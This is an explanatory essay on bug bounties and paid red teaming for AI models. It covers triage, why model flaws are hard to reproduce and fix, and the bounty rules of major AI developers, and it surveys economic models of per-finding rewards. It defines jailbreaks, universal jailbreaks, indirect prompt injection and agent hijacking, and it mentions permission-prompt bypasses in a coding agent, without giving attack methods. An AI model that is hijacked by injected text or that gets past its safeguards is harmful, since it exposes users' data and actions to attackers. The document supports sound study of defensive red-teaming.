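# Bug bounties and paid red teaming for AI models: what the payments reward and what they miss

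## How bug bounties work and how they came to AI models

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw that falls within published rules. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, hoping to learn of security holes their own staff missed, and the sums have grown. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025. (VRP stands for vulnerability reward program, Google's name for its bounties.) AI developers have since extended the practice to their models, where a researcher may report an answer the model gave or an action it took, even if no particular line of code contains a mistake.

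Bug bounties overlap with red teaming and vulnerability disclosure policies. Red teaming means attacking or probing a system, with its owner's consent, to find how it fails. Companies use their own staff for this and also hire outsiders. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published statement of how to report flaws and which ones the company accepts. Such a policy may or may not offer payment, and a bounty is in effect one that lists what the company will pay.

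### The life of a report

Most bounty work now runs through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd in the United States or YesWeHack and Intigriti in Europe. These firms introduce researchers to client companies, check identities and handle payments. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) is based on interviews with 13 people who had managed bounty programs at 10 organisations. The interviews are too few to show how common any practice is and give only the client's side, but they are enough to follow a bug report from start to finish.

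Before a program opens, the client sets a scale of rewards and a scope, which defines the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts or pays for reports. It also chooses between a public program, open to anyone, and a private one, open only to researchers the platform invites. Researchers then look for flaws on their own time and write up what they find, ideally with steps to reproduce it. Managers told Plantin and Hurel that it was easy to get reports but hard to get relevant ones. They described reports outside the scope, repeats of known bugs, and raw output from automatic scanners as "noise".

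Triage is the first review of a report, to check whether it is valid, new and serious enough to pass on. Clients can buy it from the platform as an extra service. According to Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*, its triage team tries to reproduce the vulnerability and may close the report as a duplicate, as spam or as out of scope before the client's reviewers consider it. HackerOne's *Report States* warns that the client may still change the severity and final status of a report that the platform's staff have validated. GitLab, a software company, tells its staff in its *HackerOne Process* to "trust but verify" the platform's work and to check again for duplicates.

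The duplicate check can determine whether a researcher gets paid. Salesforce, a business-software company, pays no bounty for duplicates, according to its *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*, so if two people do the same work, only the first to report it earns anything. Some managers whom Plantin and Hurel interviewed made exceptions to such rules at their own discretion. One paid a bonus for a detailed report even when the vulnerability was already known.

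Payment usually depends on a flaw's severity, a rating of how much harm it could do. Many security programs start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula that turns the features of a vulnerability into a number, but payers don't have to follow that score. Google tells researchers that the priority a report receives at triage is used only to order the queue. A panel later sets the reward based on the severity and impact of the underlying bug, so a report that looked urgent may earn nothing and a low-priority one may earn a substantial sum. Salesforce decides at its sole discretion whether to pay and how much.

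Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* advises clients to pay once they accept a report as a valid issue that needs fixing, which can be before they fix it. It has a separate status, "informational", for a submission that the client can reproduce but will not fix. In ordinary software that label mostly covers minor issues, but it is harder to apply to AI models, where a serious flaw may also have no ready fix.

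The program manager then has to find whoever owns the faulty product and persuade them to fix it. Some owners deny that the flaw is serious, and others try to pass it to a colleague. One manager told Plantin and Hurel that even a 90-day deadline had taken "a bit of a battle" with the company's developers. The last step is publication. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The two sides often bargain over the delay, since researchers build their reputations by describing what they found and companies want to control the timing. Researchers in private programs have less bargaining power because they have usually signed a non-disclosure agreement.

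### Four ways to pay, and who carries the risk

A standard bounty pays per finding, so the researcher bears the whole risk of finding nothing, as well as the risk that someone else has already reported the same thing. *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, draws on interviews with hackers and describes them as gig workers. Earlier research cited by Plantin and Hurel found that a few people report often and for high rewards, while most earn little or nothing.

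In a competition with a prize pool, the best performers share a fixed sum, so the sponsor knows its maximum bill in advance. Entrants risk finding nothing, and even a good finding can go unpaid if others rank higher.

When testers are paid by time, the buyer bears the risk instead, because the hours cost the same whether or not the tester finds a flaw. Bounty platforms also sell some work of this kind. HackerOne lists "Spot Checks", small engagements that pay for effort and give the client proof that someone looked for flaws.

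Developers pay nothing to many of the people who report flaws, so those people or their employers bear the full cost of the search, whether or not it finds anything. This was usual for AI before bounties arrived. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) observed that much of the knowledge about harms from AI came from academics and investigative journalists, who had limited access to the systems and often a hostile relationship with the developers.

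### Why a model flaw is not a software bug

The procedure above depends on a reviewer being able to reproduce a bug, rate it and hand it to an engineer. Each of these steps is harder with AI models. What researchers report is also usually called a "flaw", a broader term than "bug". A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or other stated policy, whether or not it counts as a security vulnerability.

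Flaws in AI models can be harder to reproduce than conventional software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability such as a buffer overflow comes from an error in code, and a tester can show that it is there. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so the same request may bring a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argued that models lack distinct "exploited" and "non-exploited" states, and that a report about a model must meet some standard of statistical validity. Their example is a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly worthless, and thousands of them might change little. A report of a repeatable way around the filter is more useful. Because outputs vary, testers of language models often give an attack success rate, the number of successful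 attacks divided by the number of attempts.

This leaves room for dispute on both sides. Cattell and colleagues pointed out that a submitter can collect examples that look damning but reveal no real flaw, and that a vendor can reject a valid report by claiming, based on figures outsiders can't check, that the system is performing within its normal limits.

Model flaws can also be harder to fix than software flaws. An engineer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but fixing a model flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or narrowing what the company offers it for. Most consumer models also run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they are using. After a change, an outsider may be unable to reproduce the original problem or tell whether the developer fixed its cause.

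The severity of a flaw can also depend on who is using the model. Cattell and colleagues imagined a model that an auditor has certified as unbiased but that later turns out to treat one unexamined group badly. Members of that group need to know about the flaw, but the model works for everyone else. Severity is even harder to judge when a model reveals dangerous knowledge. The same explanation of how a poison acts is useful to a nurse and to a murderer, so whoever sets the reward has to guess who will ask the model for it.

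Four terms recur in the rules and results of AI bug bounty programs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer has trained or set it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a whole set of forbidden requests, which makes it more useful to an attacker. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, so the victim may be a user who did nothing unusual. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, so a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

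### From browsers to language models, 1995 to 2024

This history describes each program's rules at the time, which differ from developers' current rules. Histories of bug bounties usually start with Netscape, maker of an early web browser, although Fisher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* describes an earlier offer in a magazine advertisement that few imitated. In 1995 Netscape promised $1,000 for a "severe" security flaw in a test version of its software and company merchandise for smaller bugs. The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* noted that Netscape would have the final say on what was severe. In 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser, offered $500 for each critical bug, again as judged by its own staff. Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) records that the seed money came from Linspire,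 a Linux company, and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth.

Google opened its bounty for web applications in November 2010, and the early figures help to explain why bounties spread. Staff had expected about 10 valid reports in the first week and received 43. *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research* (Mein, 2012) reported more than 1,100 legitimate issues from over 200 people by February 2012, of which 730 earned a reward, averaging roughly $560. Most of the first reporters had never filed a bug with Google before it offered money, which is decent evidence that payment brought in new people. The figures are weaker evidence of the value of their reports, because the issues ranged upward from low severity, a third or more earned nothing, and about half of the rewarded bugs were in software from some 50 companies that Google had bought.

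*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed "AI-specific exploit bounties" among its topics for further research. It left open whether existing bounties would extend to AI and whether anyone should encourage vendors to offer AI bounties. It also left open whether governments, charities or philanthropists could pay where a vendor was unwilling or unable, as with free machine-learning software that no company sells, and what "patching" an AI system would mean.

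Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), by a larger group with the same lead authors, argued that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for bias and safety problems, and that AI developers should pilot bounties for both. It also warned that a poorly specified bounty could draw talented people into work of little value, a worry close to one that economists have modelled for other kinds of paid work, and that the pool of bounty hunters might be too small to give much assurance. It acknowledged that the analogy with computer security was imperfect, and argued that in some cases a developer should pay for a finding even without a ready fix, because an accurate account of a system's limits has value for its users. As evidence that people would report to companies if companies paid, the report noted that security programs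 had already paid out many millions of dollars. Those payments show that companies received reports, but not that they received the important ones.

Twitter ran the first well-known trial in the summer of 2021 on its saliency algorithm, which predicted the most eye-catching part of a picture and cropped out the rest. Twitter had found gender and racial bias in the algorithm that May and had already moved away from using it. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited anyone with a HackerOne account to study the code and submit an assessment between July 30 and August 6. Despite its name, the challenge was a competition with fixed prizes. Twitter kept it separate from its security bounty, where a bias report would count as "not applicable".

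Twitter's AI bias bounty had five prizes totaling $7,000, including $3,500 for first place, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Four judges graded the entries, among them Ariel Herbert-Voss, a co-author of the 2020 proposal. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told Tech Brew that the scoring rubric was the hardest part. The team found plenty of research that classified harms but very little that broke them into items and assigned a value to each. The team based its rubric on the type of harm, the damage it did and the number of users it affected.

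Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* reported that one entrant found that the algorithm favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, and another found that it cropped out elderly and disabled people. But a week-long contest on a single, fairly simple algorithm is a weak basis for a general policy. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, Kenway, François and colleagues judged that the conditions under which bounties help against such harms remained "relatively unexamined".

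The large developers started their own programs in 2023 and 2024, and these at first resembled conventional software bounties. According to Cattell and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 bounty, run on Bugcrowd, covered flaws in infrastructure, meaning the software around the model. Google's AI bounty, which reached its first anniversary in December 2024, received about 150 reports that year and paid $55,000 for them, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. That was under half of one percent of Google's bounty spending. Google (2025) reported that in the same year it paid $3.4 million for 337 valid, unique bug reports on its Chrome browser, or about $10,000 per bug. The AI program paid under $400 per report, though its count may include invalid reports, which would exaggerate the gap. In April 2025, Google paid over $400,000 in rewards at a single invitation-only AI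 event, about seven times the AI program's total for 2024.

One in six of the 2024 AI reports led to important improvements, which is a respectable yield for $55,000. But these figures leave out flaws that nobody looked for and flaws that someone found but had no reason to report, so they can't show whether paying for findings brings out the flaws that matter.

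## What developers' published rules pay for

A developer's published rules show which findings it will pay for, so they are good evidence of what the company wants outsiders to look for. The large AI developers have broadly similar rules. Almost anyone can earn money for reporting a security flaw in the software around a model. Payment for getting past the model's own safeguards is much rarer, and the companies that offer it usually choose who may try.

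### OpenAI's three programs

OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000. It excluded model safety issues and asked researchers to report them through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI has since added two programs that pay for some of these issues.

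The security bounty is still the best paid of the three. OpenAI raised the maximum payment to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 it kept that maximum for base payments but raised the smaller rewards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings had more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for report quality and for a researcher's standing in a five-tier loyalty scheme can bring the total to $172,000.

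OpenAI also promised to make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the change. If a company raises its bounties without back pay, researchers who expect another increase have a reason to delay reporting what they have found.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf, for instance by operating a web browser. Researchers can earn a reward by showing that an attacker's text can take over someone else's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack has to work at least half the time. The program also covers ways of evading account bans and answers that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information.

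OpenAI's bug bounty program for abuse and safety risks excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily turn up. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue with clear recommendations for fixing or limiting it.

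OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in one field, biology, through a private program. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later round, on GPT-5.5, into a continuing Bio Bounty Program and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The program stopped covering GPT-5.5 on July 27 but continued to cover GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

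### Anthropic's private and public programs

Anthropic divides its bounties in much the same way. In its 2024 round, announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks against a safety system it had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 in a second round. Entrants tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet behind an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens content using a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The round closed on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved its participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums, provided the jailbreaks drew out information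 related to biological threats. Both rounds were invite-only because, Anthropic said, a smaller group would let it give timely feedback on submissions.

Anthropic's public bounty program on HackerOne pays for vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. In the policy dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It asks people to email safety problems to an address labelled "modelbugbounty", but the policy promises no payment for these reports. That same month, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate vulnerability disclosure program and redirected people reporting vulnerabilities to the bounty program.

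### Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Google used to handle AI flaws within a wider program on the abuse of its products. Google staff admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. In October 2025 the company set up a separate AI program with eight categories of flaw. The most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. The highest rewards apply to flagship products such as Search and Gemini. The base reward reaches $20,000, and multipliers can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

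A prompt injection can qualify for Google's bounty if the victim cannot see it and it changes the victim's account. Making Gemini hallucinate or look stupid isn't enough, according to heise's *Google*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program also excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems (roughly, cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended). In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) directed people with concerns about unsafe content to each product's feedback tool, arguing that it records the context and model version that safety staff need.

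Microsoft publishes the most detailed price list. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* sets a reward for each combination of vulnerability type, severity and report quality. A high-quality report of a critical code injection earns $30,000. "Inference manipulation", which means changing how a model responds to a request without altering the model itself, earns at most $8,000, though Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for it in December 2024. The current rules exclude content-related issues, leaks of the hidden instructions that Microsoft gives the model, and prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them.

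In February and March 2026, Microsoft offered the same $30,000 maximum for flaws in the version of Copilot built into its office software, but only to participants in a live hacking event. The event paid nothing for moderate flaws, which can earn up to $5,000 in the public program.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, pays from $250 for a low-severity security flaw to $20,000 for a critical one. It directs reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections to its safety team by email and mentions no reward for them, even for agent hijacking, which OpenAI and Google pay for. *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, reports that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data.

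The table gives the date of the latest terms, or of the latest account of them, for each program.

| Developer and program | What earns payment | Top reward | Who may enter | Terms checked as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in products and infrastructure | $100,000 base; $172,000 with bonuses | Public | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacking, other abuse with material harm | $7,500 | Public | March 2026 |
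| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, security | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | No maximum in the policy text | Public, except people under sanctions | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Invited researchers | May 2025 |
| Google, AI | Security flaws and some abuse of AI products | $20,000 base; $30,000 with multipliers | Public | October 2025 |
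| Microsoft, Copilot | Vulnerabilities that affect customers' security | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Public | April 2026 |
| xAI, security | Vulnerabilities with security impact | $20,000 | Public | February 2026 |
| Meta, as described by the Future of Life Institute | Privacy and security issues | Not stated | Not stated | July 2025 |

### Why a software hole usually earns more than a safeguard bypass

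OpenAI's top price for a jailbreak has risen relative to its top price for a software vulnerability. In 2023 a vulnerability could earn $20,000 and a jailbreak nothing. By the autumn of 2025 the maximums were $100,000 and $25,000, and they are now $100,000 and $50,000 before bonuses. A universal jailbreak in biology therefore earns more than most critical vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, for which the base payment is at most $30,000. But OpenAI pays this much only for that kind of jailbreak, and only to researchers it has accepted. An ordinary jailbreak still earns nothing from the public programs of OpenAI, Google or xAI. Microsoft's top price for code injection is nearly four times its top price for inference manipulation.

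One possible reason is what a flaw is worth to an attacker. A hole in a server may expose the data of millions of customers, while a jailbreak usually affects only the conversation of the person who typed it. Microsoft and OpenAI both make this distinction, paying for prompt injection only if it can harm someone other than the attacker. This would also explain the exception for biology, where one person's conversation could endanger many others. It does not easily explain why the biology reward is half that for an exceptional software flaw. Perhaps companies pay more to prevent losses to themselves and their customers, though none of them gives this reason.

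The explanation that model flaws are hard to fix has better support, because the companies give it themselves. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023, and its safety program still looks for discrete fixes. Kotsovinos and Flynn wrote that content problems call for long-term safety training across a whole model, which doesn't suit a process that closes one report at a time. The jailbreak bounties also fit this explanation. Anthropic's two rounds tested safety systems that were still in development, so the company could act on a report before release. A classifier is also easier to update than the model it guards.

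It can also be hard to prove that an attack works. For universal jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic handle this by using a fixed set of questions, so that a judge can count how many the model answers. For agent hijacking, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time, which is clear but excludes some dangerous attacks. A malicious email that takes over an agent one time in five would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people whose agents read it could expect about 200 successes.

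Finally, the price may depend on how many people can find a flaw. Ordinary jailbreaks are so common that paying generously for each could bring in more reports than a company could read. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for client companies, suggests $5,000 to $10,000 for a critical AI security report. For safety findings, it recommends fixed sums, such as $250, because many methods can trigger the same issue.

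Google's software bounties offer indirect evidence that the supply of bug finders affects rewards. As AI tools made bugs easier to find, Google cut its Chrome rewards and raised the maximum for Android to $1.5 million, according to *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026). *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (ThaiCERT, 2026) described this as a move to reward quality and real-world impact over volume. But OpenAI had access to the same kind of tools and raised its security rewards across the board six months later, so a larger supply of finders does not always lower rewards.

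These explanations overlap, and the rules alone aren't enough to tell which of them apply. The fixing and proving explanations seem the strongest because they account for both the general exclusion of jailbreaks and the form of the exceptions.

### How the conditions of payment steer effort

Researchers can learn more from the conditions attached to a reward than from its advertised size. Anthropic's public program pays only for the first report of a vulnerability that its staff can fully reproduce, and xAI considers only the earliest valid report. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty reserved its $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Such rules encourage people to report quickly and keep the company from paying twice for the same information. They also make popular targets less attractive to researchers. If five equally fast teams are all certain to find the same jailbreak, each has a one-in-five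 chance of winning the $25,000, worth $5,000 on average, and may decide that the work isn't worth it.

A second report of a model flaw can also provide information that a second report of a software bug usually doesn't. Because a model's answers vary, an independent success is evidence that the first was not a fluke and that other people are likely to find the same method. A rule that pays only the first finder gives nobody a reason to supply that evidence. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" without repeating the word "first", so it is unclear whether a second finder would be paid.

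It can also be hard to tell what counts as the same flaw. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause. In ordinary software an engineer can often trace them to the same piece of code, but two different jailbreaks might share a cause that nobody outside the company can see. Even for software, a company can define duplicates broadly. When Anthropic issued the May 2026 policy, it was working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and it warned that it would probably close reports of such bypasses as duplicates if the fix covered them. A researcher could therefore be the first to find a particular bypass and still earn nothing. Microsoft similarly excludes categories of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations.

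Partial awards should make a jailbreak prize less all-or-nothing, but they do this poorly when the company alone decides the amount. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, someone who got nine of the ten answers had no guaranteed payment. The company would presumably have wanted to know about such a near miss at once, but the researcher had a reason to keep quiet and work on the tenth question. A published price for each additional answer would have reduced that conflict and let applicants estimate their earnings before they agreed to keep their findings confidential.

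Companies also keep discretion over payment in their security programs. xAI states that it is never obliged to pay and that its past rewards set no precedent, so a researcher cannot count on earning what someone else did for a similar flaw. Microsoft reserves the right to reject submissions too, but it publishes a price list showing what an accepted one should earn. The amount depends partly on the quality of the report, so a critical code injection earns $30,000 with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a low-quality one.

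OpenAI goes further and ties the top reward in its safety program to recommended fixes. This saves its engineers time and discourages people from submitting a surprising model answer with no explanation. It also favours flaws that an outsider knows how to fix. Someone who can't inspect a model's training may still suggest that an agent ask for confirmation before it sends an email, but will have little to offer on why the model followed the attacker's text. The condition draws effort toward the software around the model. It also works against a 2020 proposal by Brundage, Avin and colleagues that developers sometimes pay for findings with no ready fix.

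Companies can also use conditions to steer testers toward particular products. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI would set aside bonus pools for short campaigns on newly launched features. Anthropic does roughly the opposite, treating features in beta or research preview as "non-core" for their first month. OpenAI's bonuses bring in outside testers when a feature has had the least use, while Anthropic's rule gives its own staff time to find early mistakes.

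### What the companies paid

A maximum reward is the most a company promises to pay, and it may never have paid that much. None of these rules include how many people earned the top reward, how much a typical finding earned, or how many reports the company rejected and why. Occasional published totals provide only some of this information. *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty to catch AI abuse*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, reported that OpenAI's security program had rewarded 409 issues since April 2023. Without the number of rejected reports, nobody can calculate a researcher's chance of being paid.

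Google's figures show that published rules can be a misleading guide to where the money goes. Kotsovinos and Flynn reported in October 2025 that the company had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues. At an invitation-only event that April, Google paid $400,000 and received about 70 reports, an average of roughly $5,700 per report. If the larger total includes the event, nearly all the money Google had paid for AI flaws went to researchers it had invited, although its standing program was open to the public.

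## Economic models of paying per finding

Economists use mathematical models to study how much work a reward brings in and what researchers would have done without it, which the companies' published rules don't show. They assume that researchers weigh the expected reward against the cost of searching, and from this they derive what researchers will do. The conclusions are only as good as the assumptions, most of which economists made with software bugs in mind.

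### A race between researchers and attackers

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, treat a bounty program as a race to find bugs. The vendor moves first. It chooses when to release its software, and it sets one bounty for severe bugs and another for minor ones. More testing before release leaves fewer bugs but costs the vendor sales. Three groups then see these terms and decide how hard to search. Expert researchers look for severe bugs, non-expert researchers can find only minor ones, and attackers ignore minor bugs because they are worth so little to them. (Experts could look for minor bugs too, but Gal-Or and colleagues concentrate on the case in which they don't.)

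If a researcher is the first to find a bug, they collect the bounty. If an attacker is first, they exploit it. Anyone who finds the bug later gets nothing, because the vendor pays only for the first report and an attack usually alerts the vendor, which then fixes the bug.

An expert looking for severe bugs has an expected payoff of

K·P·(r + p) − ½cα²

where

- K is the probability that a severe bug remains in the software at release
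- P is the probability that this expert finds the bug first, if it is there
- r is what the gain in reputation is worth to the expert in money
- p is the bounty
- c is how costly it is for the expert to search
- α is how hard the expert searches.

The first term is the expected reward and the second is the cost of searching. Because effort is squared, searching twice as hard costs four times as much. Attackers make the same kind of calculation, with their illicit profit in place of r + p and their own search cost.

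In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a higher bounty for severe bugs makes experts search harder, so they find bugs before attackers do more often. In the main version, attackers search as hard as before. In an alternative version in the appendix, attackers search less because they are less likely to find a bug first.

The vendor's best bounty for a severe bug rises with the damage an attack would do and with the profit attackers would make. It falls by 50 cents for every extra dollar of reputational value the expert gets from a report, so a vendor whose public thanks can help an expert's career can pay less cash.

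In the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, the best bounty for a minor bug is half of what the vendor can expect to lose if it leaves users to find the bug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minor bug costs the vendor $2,000 if users find it, which happens half the time. A report then saves the vendor $1,000 on average, so the best bounty is $500. A higher bounty would bring in more reports, but the vendor would save less on each. The fraction is exactly half because reports in the model rise in proportion to the bounty. If doubling the bounty brought in only 41% more reports, the best bounty would be a third of the expected loss.

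Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a vendor earns more with a bounty program than without one whenever its most profitable bounties are above zero. This result is fairly weak, because a vendor that gained nothing by paying would set its bounties at zero. It also ignores the fixed cost of running a program. They also find that a vendor with a program releases its software earlier, with more bugs, because it can rely on outsiders to report some of them afterwards. In a revised version published in 2026, they describe this second result as narrow and most plausible for vendors that can keep up with reports and turn them into safe fixes.

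*On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) points out that attackers would never find some bugs, and would find others only after the software was obsolete, so the idea of a race doesn't apply to every severe bug. A vendor gains little by paying for the bugs it doesn't apply to, and patching one may even alert attackers to it.

### How much effort a bigger reward buys

The alternative version of the model allows a simple calculation. Leave out the attackers and suppose that n identical experts are looking for the same bug. Each expert's chance of winning is 1/n, multiplied by that expert's effort and divided by the average effort of the others. When everyone is searching equally hard, a little extra effort raises an expert's expected reward at a rate of K(r + p)/(nα) and the cost at a rate of cα. Experts stop adding effort when the two are equal, which gives

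α = √(K(r + p)/(nc))

Each expert's effort therefore rises with the square root of the total reward, r + p, which combines the bounty and the value of reputation. Doubling r + p raises effort by about 41%, since √2 is about 1.41. Doubling the bounty alone raises effort less, because reputation doesn't double with it. If the bounty and reputation were initially worth the same, effort would rise by only about 22%.

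Much of this extra effort goes into competing with other experts. They all search harder by the same amount, so each still has a one-in-n chance of winning. Suppose that ten experts are looking for a bug that has a 50% chance of existing, and that finding it is worth $20,000 in money and reputation. Each wins $1,000 on average, and the formula implies that each puts in effort worth $500. If the reward doubles, the cost of their effort doubles to $1,000 each, although they search only 41% harder. The formula overstates the waste because it assumes that someone always finds the bug if it exists. In practice, some of the extra effort would find bugs that everyone would otherwise miss.

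In the main version of the model, effort is proportional to the reward, so doubling r + p raises effort by 100%. The difference between 41% and 100% comes entirely from the formula for an expert's chance of winning, and neither figure is a forecast. Gal-Or and colleagues chose their main formula partly because it was easier to solve. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds the cost of triage to the model and uses the appendix formula because it lets researchers and attackers respond to each other's effort.

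Under the square-root formula, doubling the number of experts reduces each one's effort by 29% but raises the group's total effort by 41%. Using their main formula, which includes attackers, Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that a vendor running a private program should invite fewer experts than there are attackers. Their solution gives about five experts for ten attackers, or about 50 for 100. Inviting more would reduce each expert's chance of winning, weakening their incentive to work hard.

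### Racing, duplicated work and hoarding

Competition limits the number of searchers even in a program open to everyone. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suppose that each person knows their own cost of searching and joins only if the expected prize covers it. If several people find the same bug, one of them, picked at random, gets the prize. Each extra searcher lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so the number who join stays small even when the crowd is huge.

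In an invented example, a bug certainly exists and the prize for finding it is $10,000. Anyone who searches has a 50% chance of finding it, and the lowest cost of searching for anyone is $2,500. On average, only about three people would search, however many were free to enter. There would be an 80% chance that at least one of them found the bug, and about half of all finds would earn nothing because the prize went to someone else.

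Gersbach and colleagues suggest attracting more searchers by planting an artificial bug with its own prize, which gives people a reason to search even where real bugs are rare. In their model, a single planted bug is enough. It helps most when the company has a small budget or values the real bugs highly.

Most real programs pay whoever reports a bug first instead of choosing a finder at random. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) observes that the race to submit first often leads to reports without essential details. A slower researcher may send the vendor a more useful report and get nothing because it counts as a duplicate. In ordinary bug tracking, by contrast, developers encourage people to reproduce one another's reports.

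A first-finder rule should discourage researchers from hoarding findings, since anyone who waits may lose the reward. But waiting can earn them more if the reward is likely to rise. Suppose a researcher could get $10,000 for a finding today or $20,000 next month. Waiting earns more on average if the chance that someone else reports the flaw first, or that the company fixes it, is below 50%. The temptation to wait is greatest with flaws that few other people could find, which may be the ones a company most needs to hear about.

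*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes an auction, proposed by the researcher Ozment, in which the reward starts low and rises steadily until someone reports a bug. Researchers are tempted to wait for a higher reward, but if they wait too long, a rival may report the bug first. The starting reward and rate of increase are difficult to set without knowing how hard the bug is to find or how many people are looking.

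Researchers also have a reason not to share what they learn. Someone who discovers that a promising method doesn't work could save others a week by telling them, but those others are rivals, so ten people may each spend a week on the same failed method. The company receives only successful reports, so it won't learn about these failures, which would be some evidence that its product can withstand the method.

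### Why researchers move to new programs

Researchers can also avoid competition by moving to another program. Maillart and colleagues modelled what a researcher can expect to earn by staying with one program. They assumed that the chance of finding each further bug is a fixed fraction of the chance of finding the one before. If the rewards for later bugs rise more slowly than the chance of finding them falls, the researcher has less and less reason to stay.

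Maillart and colleagues examined 35 public programs on HackerOne. They estimated the expected payoff for each number of bugs by multiplying how often researchers found that many by the total reward for doing so. Within a single program, the expected payoff fell by nearly two-thirds between the first bug and the tenth. Across all the programs together, it rose by about 55% over the same range, so researchers did better by switching programs than by continuing to search one. The calculation leaves out the cost of searching, which they could not observe. It also can't distinguish researchers who ran out of bugs from those who lost interest.

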